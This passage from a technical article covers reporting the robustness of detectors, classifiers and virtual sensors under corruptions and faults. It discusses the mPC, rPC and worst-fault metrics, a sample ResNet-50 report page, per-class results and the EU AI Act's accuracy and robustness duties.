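| Smoke | 39.1% | 40.7% |
| Muddy water | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| Firelight | 9.9% | 14.5% |
| Dust | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| Low light | 0.0% | 0.0% |

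YOLOv11's average over the nine conditions on SARD is 36%, which is a poor guide to its recall in either rain or low light. None of the three detectors finds anyone in the darkest condition on either dataset, even though that condition leaves 4.5% of the light, about as much as a dim dusk. Average precision is also at most 0.01 there, so the threshold does not explain the failure.

The bootstrap gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0% for these results, because resampling pictures without detections can never produce a detection. This makes the zero look more certain than it is. If the detector's results for the 1,097 people in SARD were independent, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit would be about 0.3%.

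The result on real photographs was also close to that zero. YOLOv11 found 2 of the 759 people in 300 pictures taken at dusk or night. Darkness may explain most of the difference from its daylight results, but these were city scenes with people of different sizes, so the unfamiliar setting probably contributed.

Rain and blur hurt detection far more on HERIDAL than on SARD, though not necessarily because of altitude. The benchmark scales the length of the blur with image size, so at the highest severity the blur is 100 pixels long on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, while most people in both sets are roughly 32 to 96 pixels across. A blur result is therefore hard to apply to another camera unless the report gives the size of the images and of the people in them.

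Recall doesn't measure false alarms, which corruption can also increase. Strong glare on SARD lowers another detector's recall from 87.9% to 62.9% and raises its false alarms from 33 to 655. Its precision falls from 96.7% to 51.3%, so almost half of the boxes that an operator checks contain nobody. In low light, the operator instead sees no boxes and can't tell whether nobody is there or the detector has stopped working.

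Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tried to fix the low-light failure by training the detectors on milder darkness. At the highest severity, which they left out of training, YOLOv11's recall on SARD rose from zero to 18.8% and RT-DETR's to 5.9%. But RT-DETR lost more than three points of recall in 17 of the 24 other corrupted conditions, and on the real night pictures YOLOv11 found only four people, up from two. They recommend reporting a fix's effect on all conditions and on real pictures.

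### Average performance under corruption

For detectors, the usual averages come from Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, who adapted ImageNet-C to detectors for driving scenes. If $P_{c,s}$ is a detector's performance under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and the relative performance under corruption (rPC) are

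$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{s}P_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of corruption types and $N_s$ the number of severities. If $P$ is accuracy, mPC is the mean corrupted accuracy and rPC is retention. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC but also require every entry to include clean performance and rPC. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) applies both measures to 19 corruption types and warns that a detector with a higher mPC may still deteriorate faster.

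Brandt and colleagues use the same formulas for virtual sensors, which estimate a quantity such as heart rate from other measurements. They apply ten kinds of fault at 20 severities to one input channel at a time and measure the root-mean-square error. Because $P$ is an error here, lower is better for both scores. An rPC of 1 means that faults do not raise the error on average, and an rPC of 2 means that they double it.

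They also include a trivial predictor that always gives the training data's average. Its error on the heart-rate data works out to about 22.8 beats per minute. The table compares four of their nine models on that data. TST-F2F is a transformer that first learned to reconstruct faulty signals. The last column gives the lowest severity at which any single fault makes the model no better than the trivial predictor.

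| Model | Clean error (beats per minute) | mPC (beats per minute) | rPC | mPC divided by trivial error | Severity at which it is no better than trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 2.4 | 5.3 | 2.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 7.4 | 9.7 | 1.31 | 0.42 | Not reached |
| PatchTSMixer | 9.3 | 10.3 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| TST-F2F | 15.5 | 23.5 | 1.52 | 1.03 | 0.05 |

ModernTCN has the best mPC of the nine models and the worst rPC. Its rPC is high because faults more than double its small clean error. PatchTSMixer has the best rPC, but its error is almost four times ModernTCN's with intact sensors and about twice ModernTCN's with faulty ones, so ModernTCN is the better choice for anyone who wants a small average error. TST-F2F also beats ModernTCN on rPC, although under faults it is slightly worse on average than always giving the same answer.

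xLSTM-Mixer has the best result in the last column, where it outperforms the trivial predictor under every fault tested. A manufacturer might accept its larger average error if a wildly wrong reading would be dangerous.

ModernTCN's high rPC is more worrying on another dataset, where the task is to estimate tyre temperature. It has the lowest clean error of all nine models, 2.4 degrees, but also the highest mPC, 11.4 degrees, which is worse than the trivial predictor's error of about 8.3 degrees. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, has a clean error of 3.7 degrees and an mPC of only 4.4. A buyer who saw only clean errors would choose ModernTCN, which would probably give poor estimates once a sensor failed.

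The trivial predictor also helps interpret good rPC scores. On data from a simulated chemical plant, faults raise the average error of six models by 1% or less. But these models' errors under faults are 77% to 82% of the trivial predictor's, so they have little accuracy to lose.

Researchers should also report whether the tested system includes a fault detector. In one experiment, Brandt and colleagues replaced the faulty channel with its average value from training. With this replacement, a transformer trained with randomly missing sensors had an average rPC of 1.03 over the nine datasets, compared with 1.48 in the main test. The lower figure is based on the assumption that the system detects every fault and identifies the failed sensor.

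### Ranking by the worst fault

An average can hide one fault that ruins a model's predictions. Windmann and colleagues therefore rank forecasting models by their worst result over eight kinds of sensor fault. They divide the mean squared error under fault $p$ by the clean error and take the largest ratio:

$$D_p=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_p}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad D_{\text{worst}}=\max_p D_p .$$

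Each $D_p$ is an average over severities, so $D_{\text{worst}}$ describes the worst kind of fault rather than the worst single condition. It can still hide a failure that occurs only at high severity.

Ranking by the average of the eight ratios gives much the same order. The two rankings are identical on two of the four datasets and put the same model first on three. Across all four datasets, they disagree on 6 of the 84 pairs of models, and four of those are on Traffic, a dataset of road-occupancy readings. In this table, the numbers in brackets are ranks.

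| Model | Worst degradation | Average degradation | Average error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 1.177 (1) | 1.081 (2) | 0.740 |
| SeasonalNaive | 1.210 (2) | 1.087 (3) | 1.381 |
| ModernTCN | 1.265 (3) | 1.111 (4) | 0.639 |
| GRU | 1.284 (4) | 1.071 (1) | 0.778 |
| TSMixer | 1.290 (5) | 1.113 (5) | 0.702 |
| PatchTST | 1.676 (6) | 1.296 (7) | 0.587 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.911 (7) | 1.293 (6) | 0.778 |

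GRU ranks fourth by worst degradation and first by average degradation. Part of that difference may be luck, because its worst degradation in two other training runs was 1.187 and 1.228, which would have ranked it second and third, respectively.

The choice between relative and absolute error matters more here than the choice between the worst fault and the average. PatchTST has the highest average degradation on Traffic but the lowest average error under faults. SeasonalNaive, which repeats the readings from 24 hours earlier, looks robust by either ratio but has by far the largest error. Windmann and colleagues therefore report the clean error and the error under the worst fault next to the ratio.

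The worst fault can also depend heavily on the training run. On air-quality data, three runs of PatchTST had nearly the same clean error, between 0.330 and 0.338, but their worst degradations were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. In the second run, a single false spike in each affected channel caused the worst degradation. The report should therefore identify the run it describes.

### A one-page report for ResNet-50

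ResNet-50 has no single intended use, so its report has to serve several kinds of readers. The following page describes the network that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested in 2019, with accuracies that come from its published corruption errors.

| Line | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.1% | How often is it right on undamaged photographs? |
| Mean corrupted accuracy | About 39% | How often is it right on the benchmark's corrupted photographs? |
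| Accuracy drop | About 37 points | How many correct answers per hundred does corruption cost, on balance? |
| Retention | About 0.51 | What share of its clean accuracy is left? |
| Best corruption type | Brightness, 68% | Which corruption does it handle best? |
| Worst corruption type | Impulse noise, 23% | Which corruption does it handle worst? |
| Test conditions | 50,000 photographs, 15 types at five severities, all with equal weight | What does the average cover? |
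| Margin for photographs | At most 0.4 points either way | Would other photographs of the same kind change the result? |
| Interval for corruption types | About 33% to 45% | How much might a different list of corruptions change it? |
| Training runs | One | Does the result describe a network or a training method? |
| Training data | Clean ImageNet training photographs | Had the network already seen these corruptions? |
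| Augmentation | Standard cropping and mirroring | Did training include anything that resembles them? |
| Preprocessing | Stored ImageNet-C files at 224 pixels, with no further resizing or cropping | Can someone else repeat the test? |
| Adaptation | None, with batch-normalization statistics fixed | Did the network adjust to the test pictures? |

The accuracy drop and retention could be cut first, because readers can calculate both from the first two lines. In a paper about a method for improving robustness, one of them is worth keeping, next to the same figure for a network without the method. Most readers also don't need the best corruption type. The worst type could be cut too if the page links to the accuracies for all 75 conditions, but many readers will never open the link.

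The page leaves out the mCE of 76.7, which is useful mainly for comparison with papers that report only mCE. It also leaves out effective robustness, which belongs in a table that compares networks.

The claim determines which of the remaining lines matter. A developer needs the interval for corruption types to say anything about corruption in general, but not to report how this network did on ImageNet-C. One training run is enough unless the claim is about a training method.

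The accuracy is hard to interpret without the lines on training and adaptation. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* found that well-tuned training with two kinds of random noise was enough for a ResNet-50 to match the previous best result on ImageNet-C. Adaptation alone raises a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from about 39% to 51%. If the developer did nothing special, it is better to write "none" than to leave the line blank, because a blank could also mean that they forgot to mention something important.

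### Expected frequencies or a minimum for each type

The 39% on this page gives all 15 corruption types equal weight and includes no clean pictures. A developer who knows roughly what mix of pictures a product will receive can better estimate its overall accuracy by weighting the accuracy on each kind, including clean pictures, by its expected share.

Suppose that someone uses ResNet-50 to sort holiday photographs. Of the pictures, 80% are clean, 10% are too bright, 6% have motion blur and 4% show fog. The network's accuracies on these are 76%, 68%, 39% and 46%, so the expected accuracy is

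$$0.80\times76+0.10\times68+0.06\times39+0.04\times46\approx 72\%.$$

This is much closer than 39% to what the user will experience. It still assumes that the five severities of each corruption are equally common, but the developer could correct this by weighting the severities too. Weighting works well here because each mistake does about the same harm, and it matters little if most of them occur on foggy days.

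It works badly when the failures occur together and the consequences are serious. The next table compares YOLOv11's recall on SARD with that of an invented detector that does worse in daylight but better in smoke and darkness. The shares of flights are also invented, and each flight has the same number of people to find.

| Condition | Share of flights | YOLOv11 | Invented detector |
|---|---|---|---|
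| Clear daylight | 90% | 89.1% | 85% |
| Rain | 6% | 85.5% | 82% |
| Smoke | 3% | 39.1% | 60% |
| Low light | 1% | 0% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 86.5% | 83.7% |

YOLOv11 has the better weighted average, but on one flight in a hundred it would find nobody. An agency that required a recall of at least 30% in every condition would reject YOLOv11 because of its recall in low light and accept the other detector. It could also keep YOLOv11 for daylight and use another search method in the dark. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend restricting use in this way and note that measuring light on board requires few resources.

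The weights are uncertain too. If more than about 6% of flights took place in low light, and correspondingly fewer in clear daylight, the invented detector would have the better average as well. Calculating this break-even point is a good way to check a weighted score. When the frequencies are largely unknown, as they often are for sensor faults, minimum scores are safer to use.

A required minimum should apply to the lower end of the 95% interval, not to the measured value. Suppose a detector must find at least 30% of people in smoke, and it finds 66 of 200, or 33%. The margin is about 6.5 points, so its true recall could easily be below 30%, and the test has not shown that it meets the requirement.

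### Results by class

A classifier can meet a minimum accuracy for fog and still miss most pedestrians in it, if it does well enough on cars and empty roads. Developers should therefore also report accuracy by class under each important corruption.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, measured the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on each class of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with equal numbers of pictures. Cats were usually the weakest class on clean pictures, and they were also the weakest when an attacker altered the pictures. But dogs were the weakest under most ordinary corruptions, and the gap was especially large under frost and pixelation. A developer who tested only on clean pictures would therefore have misidentified the weakest class under most corruptions.

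High accuracy on one class can also be misleading. Under Gaussian noise, the network was very accurate on frogs, but it also labeled many pictures from other classes as frogs. A network that always predicted "frog" would classify every frog correctly. The report should therefore include each class's precision or a table of which classes the model confuses.

Training can also shift errors from one class to another. When Benz and colleagues gave mistakes on cats 100 times the usual weight in training, accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. A score for an important class should always appear beside the overall score.

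Accuracy for a single class is reliable only if the test set has enough pictures of that class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so an accuracy of 39% for one class under one corruption has a margin of error of about 13.5 points either way. Choosing the weakest of the 1,000 classes from such figures would mostly pick classes that scored low by chance. It is more sensible to report accuracy for broad groups, such as dogs or vehicles, or to collect more pictures of the few classes that matter for the product.

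### What the EU AI Act requires

Providers of some products will be legally required to report part of this information. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's page *Article 15*, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle, and should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

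Article 15 requires that declaration for accuracy, while the duty to describe robustness comes from Article 13, on transparency. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect either. If a detector counted as high-risk and failed in low light, its provider would therefore have to say so rather than report only its clean accuracy.

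The articles don't prescribe a corruption benchmark or a minimum score, so providers must decide what level is "appropriate". Article 15 leaves measurement methods to later work, which the Commission is to encourage together with benchmarking authorities and others. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. In practice, one provider could declare an average over mild corruptions and another an average over severe ones, and buyers would struggle to compare them. Stating the test conditions, as the ResNet-50 page does, would at least let buyers see the difference.

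These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Article 15*.

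Even then, the amended Act exempts models that developers build and use only for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A ResNet-50 used only in a robustness study would therefore need no such declaration. Cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, and Articles 13 and 15 don't apply to them directly.
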